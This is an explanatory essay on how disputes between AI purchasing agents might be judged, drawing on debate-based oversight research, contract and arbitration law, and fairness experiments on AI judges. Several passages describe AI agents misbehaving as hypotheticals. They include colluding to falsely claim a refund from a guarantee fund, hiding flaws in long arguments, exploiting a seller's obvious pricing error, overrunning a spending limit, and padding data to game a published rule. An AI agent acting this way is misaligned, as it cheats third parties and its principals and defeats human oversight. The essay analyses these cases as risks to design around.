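Researchers choose questions with one right answer and make sure one debater defends it. In a real dispute, both sides may be wrong. The buyer's agent might say 8% of the merges are bad and the seller's agent might say none are, when the true figure is 3%. A judge who has to pick a side will be wrong either way, so the rules should let the judge reach a finding that neither agent proposed.

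There may also be no right answer. Michael and colleagues told their judges to choose the answer the question's author had marked as correct, even if the question was ambiguous. They point out that this wouldn't work for questions from real users, where the answer can depend on the user's situation and purpose. A debate over "usable" could reveal what each side knew about the other's needs, but the arbiter would still have to decide what the word should mean.

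The advocates may be unequal too. Debate experiments often use two copies of the same model, while a large seller could use a much better agent than a small buyer can afford. Critics of adversarial trials have long complained that skill and money distort the result. Michael and colleagues suggest having the same AI model argue both sides, which a marketplace could arrange. The advocates would then be equally skilled, but the seller might still have records that the buyer has not seen.

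Unlike debaters in an experiment, the parties can settle. Suppose a ruling would give either the buyer or the seller the whole $40 and cost each of them $5. If both think the odds are even, the buyer should accept anything above $15 and the seller should pay anything below $25, so they can agree on $20. But if each is 70% sure of winning, the buyer will want at least $23 and the seller will offer no more than $17. AI agents may be prone to this overconfidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that models overrate their chances even when debating copies of themselves, where the true probability of winning is 50%. Overconfident agents would send the arbiter many disputes that they should have settled.

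Sometimes the agents have a reason to agree at someone else's expense. If the marketplace has a guarantee fund that refunds buyers without charging sellers, the two agents could falsely report a defective file, collect $40 from the fund and split it. Debate offers no protection here because neither agent wants to expose the lie, so the fund would need its own advocate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that its debate test assumes the two sides really oppose each other.

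### Does AI advice help the judge?

An arbiter could also ask an AI model for advice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested how well people use advice they know is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The discussions raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but people would have done better by accepting all of the model's advice, since the model alone scored 75%.

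Some participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. They did better on the questions that the model got wrong, which are the ones where an arbiter can improve on the AI's answer. Many of the people who overcame bad advice did so by getting the model to contradict itself, which would be harder with a model that was more consistent or lied more carefully.

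The second experiment gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong.

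The freelancers earned at least $17.50 per question. At that rate, a marketplace could spend nearly half the price of the $40 dataset on careful human checking and get a result no better than the AI's first answer. The freelancers had also recorded their own view before seeing the model's, a common safeguard against deference, but they were still no more accurate than the model.

The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), says its findings apply only to the simple methods and settings it tested. The participants weren't professional arbitrators, and the models are old. The experiments tested answers, arguments and research advice, but not summaries, which may be most of what a human arbitrator working with an AI system reads. The experiments with verified quotes suggest that linking every sentence of a summary to the exact passage it describes would be a simple improvement, though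 the arbiter would still have to notice what the summary left out.

A human is most likely to improve on an AI model by having relevant knowledge that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A former restaurant inspector, for example, might know that inspectors record the most serious problems in the comments column, and could correct a model that treated the column as unimportant. An arbiter without such knowledge would have less to add.

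### What do courts do with technical cases?

Courts have long had judges who know less than the parties, and they often rely on expert witnesses. In the United States and England, each side can call its own expert and cross-examine the other side's, which is similar to debate. If only one side can afford an expert, the arrangement is closer to consultancy, with the same risk that the judge will believe a confident adviser who is wrong.

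A court can instead appoint an expert or have the parties share one. This costs less than two experts and removes the incentive to argue for whoever is paying. But a judge who can't check the expert's advice has little reason to reject it, so the ruling is likely to be only as good as the expert. The expert is most useful when the question is narrow. For the two million records, an arbiter could ask an independent specialist, or another AI model with access to the whole file, to count the mistakes in a random sample of merges. The arbiter would then decide whether that many mistakes breach the contract. A human expert would be too expensive for the $40 dataset, since at $200 an hour the fee would reach $40 in twelve minutes.

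Specialist judges reduce the knowledge gap. Germany's Federal Patent Court, for example, seats judges with scientific or technical training alongside lawyers. A marketplace could similarly send data disputes to people who have cleaned data for a living. They would need less explanation, and the marketplace could spread the cost of recruiting them over many cases. Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI judges were better at recognising correct arguments, which gives this approach some support. But specialists usually come from the trade whose disputes they decide. They may share its habits or have worked for one of the parties, like the domain-name panelists who had once represented the trademark owners in their cases.

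A burden of proof adds almost no expense and determines who loses if the judge can't tell who is right. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the consultancy says that the seller left restaurants out of the file, it can reasonably be expected to name one. If the burden were on the seller instead, the seller would have to prove that nothing was missing, which could mean compiling the list again.

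A burden of proof also helps when arguments are too long to check. Michael and colleagues describe a problem that other researchers had found in debates about physics puzzles. A dishonest debater would give an argument with many steps, and the opponent would know it was wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose the seller's agent defends its merges with such an argument, made up of 300 statistical steps. The seller wins by being obscure if the buyer has to refute the argument, but obscurity becomes a disadvantage if the seller has to prove its case in a form that the arbiter can follow. However, some correct arguments are long, and an honest seller could lose because nobody could shorten its explanation.

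Michael and colleagues suggest that judges in debates use a similar fallback and accept a position only if its defender has given positive proof of it. For agents' deals, it may make sense to put the burden of proof on whichever side can produce the evidence more easily. The seller has the original inspection records, so the arbiter could require it to show which entries it merged and why, and require the buyer to identify the merges it disputes.

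None of this settles what "usable" means, because the two sides agree on the facts. In some disputes of this kind, contract law breaks the tie by interpreting an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. This rule works best when a company has written standard terms for its customers. It is harder to apply to the $40 dataset because the two agents worked out the wording together.

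## When does the law require a human to decide?

A ruling on the word "usable" matters only if the deal binds the consultancy and the seller. Both left the bargaining to their agents, and no person read the description before the $40 was paid. In many countries the deal is still a contract. It is less certain that courts would enforce a machine's ruling on the dispute.

### Are the principals bound by a deal that nobody read?

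In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. So the consultancy can't escape the deal just by showing that none of its staff read the line about usable columns. The drafters had much simpler programs in mind, but in their official comment they anticipated software that could act autonomously and left courts free to treat it as an electronic agent too.

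UETA also lets an individual dealing with a program undo some mistakes, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on a website that gave no chance to correct it. When both sides use agents, the ordinary law of mistake usually applies instead.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted in 2024, is more detailed. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Its main rules are:

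- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did.
- The parties can agree on how to decide whose action it was. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected result is still that person's action.

Under an optional article, the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the consultancy's agent ignored its $25 limit and paid $40. If the seller had no way of knowing about the limit, the payment would stand. If the limit was in a mandate that the seller's software had received, the consultancy would have a good argument for getting its money back.

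If several companies were involved with the agent, UNCITRAL's guide to the model law suggests determining who "used" it by considering who deployed it, controlled its settings and benefited from its action. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so the user is always a person or an organisation. The model law does not settle whether the user can recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent.

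### Whose knowledge counts when software makes a mistake?

A contract between two programs can fail because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knew it. When software made the deal, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts, as the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to in *Quoine v B2C2*.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the software to offer ether, Ethereum's currency, at 10 bitcoin per ether whenever the exchange had too few orders to indicate a normal price. That was about 250 times the market rate. On 19 April 2017, the exchange ran short of orders after Quoine failed to update some of its systems. Quoine's software then closed some customers' positions by buying ether at the best available price, which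 was B2C2's.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms described a filled order as irreversible. The Singapore International Commercial Court noted this when it ruled for B2C2 at trial in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). On appeal, Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake.

Four of the five appeal judges rejected this argument. They examined what Boonen knew and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine needed to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and that he meant to exploit this. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority also thought that Quoine's customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the trades.

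The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, preferred to ask what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades took place. In his view, any human trader would have seen a fundamental mistake.

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and generally do only what a programmer has set them to do. That doesn't describe an AI agent that bargains in its own words, because if the agent agrees to pay $40 for a dataset, no programmer chose to do so. The trial judge expected the law to develop further once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

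Suppose a seller's agent misreads its price list and offers a $4,000 database for $40. A consultancy's agent writes in its log that the price must be an error, then buys immediately. The model's developer has never heard of the sale, and the consultancy doesn't see the log until the next day. If only human knowledge counts, the consultancy may be able to keep its bargain, and any company could avoid the law of mistake by buying through an agent. The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted academics who had warned against giving users of algorithms that kind of immunity.

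Part of the majority's reasoning would carry over to AI agents. A principal who told an agent to look for pricing errors and buy before sellers noticed would be in much the same position as a programmer who had designed a program to exploit mistakes. The reasoning also covers a person who runs a program, learns of a mistake before the deal closes and lets the program continue. Mance's approach might suit AI agents better, because a judge could ask what the consultancy would have thought if it had seen a $4,000 database selling for $40. Neither approach settles whether the information in an agent's log counts as its principal's knowledge. UNCITRAL considered a rule on state of mind for its model law, but left the matter to judges.

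### Does an arbitrator have to be human?

Arbitration laws differ on this point:

| Law | Rule |
|---|---|
| France, domestic arbitration | Only a natural person with full legal rights can serve as arbitrator |
| France, international arbitration | No such rule |
| Netherlands, Portugal and Spain | Arbitrators are natural persons with legal capacity |
| England | Silent |
| United States, federal law | Silent |
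| California, from January 2027 | An arbitrator may not delegate any part of the decision to generative AI |

If a French contract names a company as arbitrator, the company can only organise the arbitration, so an AI model named as arbitrator presumably could not decide the dispute either. A separate French law prevents online arbitration services from relying solely on automated processing of personal data.

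A statute that doesn't say whether an arbitrator must be human is hard to interpret. England's Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it when the arbitrator dies. It also lets a court remove an arbitrator who is physically or mentally incapable. The drafters clearly assumed that arbitrators would be human, but that doesn't mean they decided to exclude anything else.

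The US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. The law professor Amy Schmitz says in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that this principle favours enforcing an AI model's ruling if two companies agreed in writing to let it decide. But she considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

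### How much help can a human arbitrator take from AI?

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 574, which contains the state's new rule. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), also bars arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information outside the record unless they first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

The word "delegate" is hard to apply. An arbitrator who asks an AI model to decide the case and signs the answer has clearly delegated the decision, while one who decides alone and has the model correct the spelling has not. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator falls between these cases because it analyses the issues and drafts an award for a human to revise. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an earlier draft of the bill that the service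 would be unavailable for arbitrations in California. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the proposal would make it "virtually unusable".

Lawmakers later removed a sentence that might have helped the service. It would have made arbitrators responsible for the whole award regardless of any AI tools that assisted their decision-making, which implied that some assistance was acceptable (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). The final law expressly allows lawyers to use AI for assistance but has no matching sentence for arbitrators. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the lawyers' version of the ban as permitting help with research and drafting (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026). A court could read the arbitrators' version the same way, but "any part" of the decision-making process is strict language.

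The California rule restricts arbitrators who use generative AI, but doesn't address two companies that agree to have no human arbitrator at all. It sets no specific penalty for an arbitrator who breaks it, so the most likely consequence is a challenge to the award. It may also conflict with federal law. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could be invalid, because states may not interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration that federal law protects. That argument would fail if the Supreme Court decided that arbitration under federal law requires a human arbitrator.

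*LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first US case on an arbitrator's alleged use of AI, ended without resolving the issue. A customer of the video-game company Valve lost an arbitration and asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. He argued that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI, and so had exceeded his powers and committed misconduct. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the final briefs, over the holidays. The customer said the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and had wanted to finish before a trip.

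Some of the evidence was weak. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI wrote one paragraph of the award, and ChatGPT answered that the style suggested AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Valve's reply that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned the customer's lawyer over AI-fabricated citations. Valve added that the petition quoted an 1853 case using words that do not appear in it.

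The customer had a better point about the award's contents. It included statements about the game platform Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from China, and he said none of these came from the evidence. If he was right, the parties had no chance to respond to them, which would be a problem whether the arbitrator got them from ChatGPT or a newspaper. That still might not have been enough to cancel the award, because US courts generally can't review an arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that even an invented citation would be enough on its own.

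In December 2025 the court dismissed the case because it did not involve more than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear this kind of claim. Most challenges to small US awards would go to state courts for the same reason. No later ruling seems to have decided how much of an award an arbitrator may leave to AI.

### Would a foreign court enforce an AI's award?

When the loser's money is in another country, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member countries. If the hypothetical hospital that received the wrong MRI scanner from a German company won an arbitral award, it could take the award and the arbitration agreement to a German court. The court would have to enforce the award unless one of a short list of exceptions applied, and it could not reconsider which scanner the hospital ordered.

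The Convention doesn't define an arbitrator or specify that one must be human. A court might therefore begin by asking whether a ruling from an AI model is an arbitral award at all. If it is, these exceptions are the most likely to cause trouble:

| Reason for refusing enforcement | How it might apply to an AI award |
|---|---|
| The tribunal was not what the parties agreed to | The contract promised "an arbitrator", and the loser expected a person |
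| A court in the seat, the legal home of the arbitration, has set the award aside | The law there requires a human |
| A party could not present its case | The model missed a submission, or used material that the party never saw |
| The award violates the enforcing country's public policy | The court considers human judgment essential to a fair process |

Companies that want an AI to decide can reduce these risks by naming the AI in the contract, choosing a seat whose law doesn't require a human, and letting both sides check what the model received. They can't do much about public policy, because each country applies its own. Courts usually interpret the public policy exception narrowly, which favours enforcement, but there seems to be no reported case of a foreign court ruling on an award made entirely by AI.

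### What do Europe's AI and privacy laws require?

The EU's AI Act does not ban AI arbiters, but it classifies AI as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The same category covers AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration. *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) is therefore too broad in stating that the Act does not address decentralised or non-state dispute resolution. A private service whose AI model applies the law to each dispute probably falls inside the category. Kleros may well fall outside it, since its program organises a vote among jurors and doesn't analyse the case.

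Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. AI that performs only a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting documents, may be exempt. The Act's introduction says that AI should support judges and not replace them. Courts use the introduction to interpret the rules, but it creates no duty by itself.

These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators later agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus.

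Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already lets individuals object to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A binding ruling on who owes money could qualify, though a court might hesitate if only $40 were at stake. Companies don't have this right, so the consultancy couldn't use it, but someone buying a used bicycle might.

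Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or that the person explicitly consents to. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In practice, many services would have to offer human review on request. The escrow resolver that calls a human only when its AI model is unavailable or unsure would not meet that requirement.

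A quick human signature may not be enough either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by a German company was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily, even though the lenders formally made the final choice. By the same reasoning, a dispute service might violate Article 22 if its human reviewers almost always signed what the AI recommended.

### Can a contract avoid the need for a human arbitrator?

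The two companies could avoid arbitration. Their contract could state that the seller earns the $40 only if a named AI model finds that the file matches the description. The finding would be a condition of payment, like an engineer's certificate that part of a building is complete. The escrow would pay or refund according to the finding, without an award.

If the money had already left escrow, the winner could sue for breach of contract. The court would mainly have to check what the contract said and what the model found. English courts treat an agreed expert's decision in roughly this way, and normally refuse to reopen it unless there was something like fraud or the expert departed from the instructions. No court appears to have treated an AI model's decision this way, but the argument for doing so is fairly strong when two businesses knowingly chose the model.

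The winner under this approach can't use the New York Convention, which covers only arbitral awards, so the hospital might have to bring a full lawsuit in Germany. A court might also treat the clause as an arbitration agreement despite its label, particularly if the AI was to interpret the contract and award damages. And consumer law may invalidate a clause that effectively keeps an ordinary buyer out of court.

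Parties to a digital deal can adopt the UK's Digital Dispute Resolution Rules with a single sentence, either in the contract or in computer code. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists, published the rules in 2021. They make the result of an "automatic dispute resolution process" legally binding. In such a process, the system automatically selects a person, a panel or an AI agent to decide, then carries out the decision directly.

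Disputes that don't go through an automatic process go to an arbitrator or an expert. The arbitrator should try to rule within 30 days and can be given the power to move digital assets. Parties may stay anonymous to each other, but the tribunal has to know who they are. Under these rules, an AI could decide whether to release the $40. Its decision would bind both companies by contract, but that wouldn't make it an award that a foreign court had to enforce.

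Another solution is for a human arbitrator to adopt a result that somebody else has reached. In a rent dispute in Mexico, the lease provided for a human arbitrator who would send the dispute to Kleros and include the jurors' ruling in the award. The jurors sided with the landlord, the arbitrator issued an award to that effect, and a court enforced it in 2021.

The case shows that a court can accept an award whose substance came from outside the tribunal, at least when the parties agreed to this beforehand. It supports adopting an AI's answer less strongly, because the court was dealing with a vote by jurors. The award was also domestic, so it didn't test the New York Convention. In California, an arbitrator who adopted an AI model's answer in the same way would almost certainly break the new rule. In France, such an award would have the required human signature, but the loser could argue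 that the human had not really acted as arbitrator.

### Which rules are only advice?

Much of the advice lawyers give arbitrators about AI isn't law in most places. The American Arbitration Association's guidance asks arbitrators to use independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they used. An arbitrator who ignored this guidance could lose future appointments, but doing so would not by itself invalidate an award. The parties can make such advice binding by writing it into their agreement. If the arbitrator then broke it, the losing party would have a much stronger argument for challenging the award.

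The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center advised arbitrators in its 2024 guidelines not to delegate their decision-making to AI, and to disclose AI-generated information from outside the record before relying on it. Both of California's new rules closely follow that wording. Arbitrators elsewhere can still treat the guidelines as recommendations, unless the parties or another law require otherwise.

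Businesses whose agents trade with each other may soon have more standard contract terms to choose from. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are preparing model terms for automated deals between businesses, in a European Law Institute project with UNCITRAL. The May 2026 version, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), is a working draft that the institute has not approved. Even if approved, the terms would apply only to businesses that put them in their contracts.

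## Do people accept a human's ruling more readily than a machine's?

Businesses will agree to terms like these only if they find the rulings acceptable. The agents only have to comply, and an escrow can ensure that by moving the $40 automatically. People have more ways to resist. The consultancy's owner can appeal, sue or leave the marketplace after losing. A company drafting a contract can refuse to name an AI arbiter. Voters can press for a ban, and California already has a partial one.

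People are more likely to accept a ruling against them if they think the procedure was fair. Psychologists have found that people judge this fairness, called procedural justice, by whether they had a voice, whether the judge was neutral and whether they were treated with respect. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, explain that a chance to speak helps even when it doesn't change the result, because it shows people that their view counts. It stops helping if they think the hearing is a sham. Losers also want reasons, and specific reasons satisfy them better than general ones.

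It is unclear how this applies to someone whose agent presented the entire case. The consultancy's owner may first hear of the dispute after the ruling. Nobody seems to have tested whether principals feel heard when an agent writes their complaint.

### The robot-court experiments

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man called John who loses a case. In one version he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and the terms of sale send him to arbitration. In the others he asks for bail or a lighter prison sentence. The judge was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either got a hearing or didn't, and the judge's reasoning was either easy to trace or too complex to describe. A hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. In March 2021, another 5,086 people read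 the bail case.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each feature added on average.

| Feature | Camera refund | All three cases | Bail (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human judge instead of an algorithm | +0.35 | +0.47 | +0.58 |
| A hearing | +0.46 | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can trace | +0.25 (could be chance) | +0.31 | +0.30 |

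People preferred the human, but by only about half a point. In the camera dispute, which is the closest to a disagreement over a dataset, holding a hearing raised the score more than having a human judge did. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned clearly scored about as well as a human who did neither, though a human who did both scored highest.

Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The feeling that the judge understood John accounted for 12%, and his opportunity to speak for only 2%. These shares rest on untestable statistical assumptions, but they suggest that good evidence of accuracy, which is still scarce for AI arbiters, would win over some sceptics.

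The participants were also reading about a stranger's loss, and they did so before ChatGPT existed. Someone who has just lost $2,500 might care more than they did about being understood.

### Reasons that fit the case

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested written reasons with 4,250 people in Germany. The participants read official letters about a daycare place, a university application and a refugee's request for a transfer. Some letters had an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, human decisions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. When it explained the individual case, for example by saying that the chosen daycare centres had no places left, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points.

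This favours AI arbiters in small disputes. A model can write a paragraph about the half-filled comments column for almost nothing, while a human evaluator earning 16 cents has no time to write one.

Even a letter that cited only "the applicable regulations" scored higher than one that gave no reasons, so a marketplace could gain some trust with empty explanations. Chen and colleagues warn of this danger and also of explanations that are too clear. A driver who knows that an automated judge fines red cars more heavily can repaint the car instead of slowing down. Agents would quickly exploit such knowledge. If an arbiter's published reasoning treats any column that is at least half full as usable, a dishonest seller's agent could fill blank cells with meaningless text.

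### Is a human signature enough?

Most proposals for AI judging keep a person involved. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 people, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say was rated as fair as a human working alone, even if the review was minimal. Human review closed the fairness gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar overall pattern among 264 people, who rated a decision as less fair if they thought an AI had made it alone, but not if a human had also been involved.

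If people trust a ruling as much after a human glances at it as after a careful human review, a service that wants public acceptance has little commercial reason to pay for the review. A nominal human check could make a flawed automated process look legitimate, a risk that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call "human-washing". People's trust in a signed award is therefore weak evidence that anyone read it closely.

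### When people prefer the machine

In the experiments above, people rated imaginary cases. The results look different when participants have their own money at stake. *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) let people choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money among them, and over 60% chose the algorithm. Fear that the human would be biased did not explain the choice.

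Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, used a game in which four players could each put up to 200 points into a shared project. Anyone who contributed less faced a penalty and could choose whether a computer or a human observer would impose it. In one version, a player who had contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the human could choose. Players who had contributed far less than 200 points preferred the computer when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Afterwards, they rated the two about equally fair, except that a human who chose the milder penalty was rated fairer.

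People in the wrong may prefer a machine because it won't hold their conduct against them, although only a human can earn credit for mercy. A seller who sent an empty file on purpose might be happy with an AI arbiter, while one who made an honest mistake might want a person.

A lower fairness rating also doesn't necessarily mean less obedience. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports an experiment in which 977 Americans each received 20 coins worth 10 cents apiece. Participants lost one coin every second until they pressed a button, but the rule was to wait for a signal before pressing it, and waiting cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule. When participants believed that ChatGPT had set it, 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% when they believed another person had. But following a pointless rule is easier than accepting that you lost an argument, so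 this is only indirect evidence about disputes.

### What do businesses choose?

Arbitration professionals are much more sceptical than the public. The law firm White & Case's *International Arbitration Survey Report 2025* (2025), which drew more than 2,400 respondents, asked which tasks an arbitrator could appropriately use AI for, assuming the arbitrator supervised the process and reviewed the output.

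| Task | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Calculating damages and costs | 77% |
| Summarising submissions or evidence | 66% |
| Drafting procedural parts of awards | 60% |
| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% |
| Drafting the reasoning | 23% |

The last two are central to what the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator does. But the survey provides little evidence of what businesses want, since 66% of respondents were outside lawyers, arbitrators or both, and only 3% were in-house lawyers, according to Conflict of Laws' *The 2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025). Many respondents do the work in question for a living, so they have both expertise and a reason to object.

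Companies' behavior may be better evidence. In February 2026 the association's chief executive said its AI Arbitrator had "officially one case on its docket", according to Daily Journal's *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR*. The need for both sides' consent keeps that number down, so it isn't clear evidence that companies reject the service. If each side independently had a 30% chance of agreeing, only 9% of disputes would qualify. A party that expects to lose may also refuse just to cause delay, and the service was only a few months old.

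Consumers may care less about whether the arbitrator is human than about being sent to arbitration at all. The consumer group Public Citizen describes three experiments in which people considered court more just than arbitration, whatever the outcome. They did so because arbitration was unfamiliar and seemed less legitimate, not because of its cost. In the robot-court experiments, the camera arbitration scored about 3.6 out of 7 with a human arbitrator, compared with 4.6 for a human judge deciding bail. The cases differed in other ways too, so the use of arbitration may not explain the whole gap.

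### What do Kleros's users think?

A Kleros jury combines human judgment with anonymity and financial incentives, and the surveys of its users don't show which of these they care about. In *Crowd Arbitration*, Gudkov (2020) asked jurors and other members of the Kleros community twenty questions about their skills and preferences. More than 76% of jurors were willing to discuss a case with others. On a test, 86% of jurors understood basic legal terms, but only 54% could resolve professional legal cases. The other members' figures (71%, 57% and 28%) are all close to multiples of one seventh, which suggests that very few of them took part.

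Gudkov sees the jurors' results as a sign that they can handle moderately complex disputes, but a party who lost a case might still think the procedure unfair, however competent the jurors were. Bergolla and colleagues surveyed users for their case study but call the survey exploratory. There seems to be no published comparison of how winners and losers rate Kleros's fairness. Such a comparison would be useful because people could stop seeing a human court as neutral if its voters have money on the answer, as at UMA.

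### Does someone have to answer for the ruling?

One argument for a human judge, which would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes, is that somebody must answer for the decision. The loser can demand an explanation from a human judge, and the judge can lose future work over a bad ruling, a penalty that doesn't apply to an AI model.

Human arbitrators in the United States and England have limited accountability for their rulings, since the losing party generally can't sue them over an honest mistake. A company that runs an AI arbiter could accept more responsibility by publishing the arbiter's error rate and compensating people for faulty rulings. The Air Canada case shows that a tribunal can hold a company responsible for information its software gives.

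A human signature on an AI-drafted award doesn't necessarily improve accountability. An article on the American Arbitration Association's website predicts that arbitrators will check AI drafts with extra care because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of early awards, but it is a weaker reason to trust awards made once the practice is routine.

With 30 cents at stake, few people would spend a minute finding out who was responsible. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls the possibility of appeal to a human judge an important safeguard, but here an appeal would cost far more than the claim. If the same fault affects a million purchases, the loss is $300,000 and accountability matters again. The company running the arbiter is better placed to answer for that loss than a judge who handled one of the cases.

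### Does the loser deserve reasons from a person?

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought judging was distinctive because the parties take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, adds that a hearing respects people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. On this account, a judge who can't understand someone's argument or what losing means to them isn't really giving them a hearing. The Nation (2026) similarly objects that robot judges compute but do not deliberate.

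In the robot-court experiments, a hearing raised the algorithm's score for perceived fairness about as much as the human's. This is only a partial reply, because a person can feel heard by a machine that ignored everything they said. A better reply is that responsiveness can be tested. If removing the buyer's best argument from the file never changes the AI's ruling, the hearing was a sham. If a good argument changes the ruling and a bad one doesn't, the parties have at least part of what Fuller asked for. Human judges don't always offer more, and some give only a few lines of reasons. The test can't establish whether the machine understands the loss, and someone who thinks that understanding is owed for its own sake won't be satisfied by responsiveness alone.

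That objection is hard to make about a 30-cent dispute, particularly when the loser is a company and two agents wrote all the arguments. It is stronger when the ruling has consequences beyond the refund. If a sole trader loses a 30-cent dispute and the marketplace records it as fraud, the trader could lose future customers and might reasonably want to explain the mistake to a person.

### Should people decide how the rules change?

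A ruling that "usable" includes half-empty columns becomes a rule if later arbiters follow it, and sellers will then start delivering those columns. An AI model that relies on past decisions may keep applying a rule after the trade has changed, or may change the rule without anyone noticing. The argument for human judgment is that people live under the rules, so they should decide when to revise them.

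Human arbitrators who rule in private do little to develop rules that others can follow or criticise, because few people ever see their awards. In White & Case's survey, only 39% of respondents thought commercial awards should be public with sensitive details removed, and 10% wanted them published in full. People can also change rules without judging cases, as eBay did when it asked sellers to state their return terms. A marketplace's managers could likewise define "usable" and leave the AI to apply the definition.

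This reply works well when somebody notices that a rule needs changing. Judges often notice because an unusual case makes the old rule look wrong, while managers who see only monthly totals could miss the problem. That doesn't justify paying a judge for a single 30-cent purchase, but if a million purchases depend on the meaning of the same word, having a person consider it once costs very little per purchase.

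## How many disputes could human judges handle?

Giving every complaint a human hearing would cost far more than a single ruling on a shared phrase. The payment system x402 gives an idea of the numbers involved, because anyone can count its payments. A server answers a program's request with a price, the program signs a payment, and an intermediary posts it to a public blockchain. No person approves the purchase. Coinbase started the protocol, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new foundation had taken it over.

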